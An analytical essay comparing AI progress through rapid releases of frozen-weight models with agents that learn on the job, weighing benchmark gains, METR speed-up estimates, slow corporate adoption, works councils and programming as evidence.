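The leading score on Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. Nearly all the models behind that rise had frozen weights after release, so a lack of learning on the job hasn't prevented rapid growth in what benchmarks measure. Based on the yearly rise, the fast-development world would gain about 58 points in two years, compared with the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8.

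However, benchmarks are a poor test of Patel's complaint. Most of their tasks begin and end within one session, so a model loses no marks if it would fail to improve over its next six months at work. The index is therefore much better evidence of general capability than of whether a model could replace one of Patel's editors.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's past year resembles the fast-development world, but METR's estimate of the speed-up falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Some of the most capable models are still unreleased, so customers don't yet have access to part of the gain. Faster development can raise capability well before it changes anyone's work.

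Economic use has lagged behind. In November 2026, the economist Samuel Hammond, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #193*, put adoption among the 500 largest American companies at only about half, with very low spending. Dean Ball of OpenAI still came across some of the hundred largest that didn't use coding agents. Patel takes slow adoption as a sign that models lack necessary abilities. He argues that firms hire new people all the time and would find a truly humanlike AI easier to take on, since it could read all their documents in minutes.

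Some of the delay has other causes. A large European logistics company told the head of the freight firm Flexport that it couldn't use AI because of German works councils. The company would face the same councils with a model that learned on the job, and they might oppose it more strongly because it could replace more people. These anecdotes don't show how much of the delay each cause explains.

Programming is a partial test of whether missing local knowledge holds AI back. If it does, AI should spread fastest where that knowledge is already written down, as it is in a company's code, and programming is where AI has been most useful. But software is also unusually easy to practise on and check, so the pattern fits Greenblatt's explanation too. Programming still shows that better models with frozen weights can change an occupation when they have access to the local knowledge.

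A more capable model isn't always more useful. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but in many ways less useful. He continued to work mainly with Claude Opus 5.5. This is one user's opinion, but it fits Patel's remark that models become impressive faster than they become useful.

The fast-development world would very probably be ahead in general capability after two years. Four years' worth of new models would almost certainly be better at a new problem in mathematics, while an agent that knows one firm well might be no better at it. The learning world looks more likely to be ahead in economic use, because firms already have access to more capability than they can fit into their work. That judgement is much less certain, since it assumes that many jobs depend on unwritten knowledge and that better models with notes wouldn't make up for lacking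 it.

If agents in the learning world could also combine their experience, they might catch up in general capability too, because they could draw on a million work-years from every occupation, which no developer can buy today. But combining that experience would mean repeatedly training a shared model on it, so developers would be releasing new versions again.
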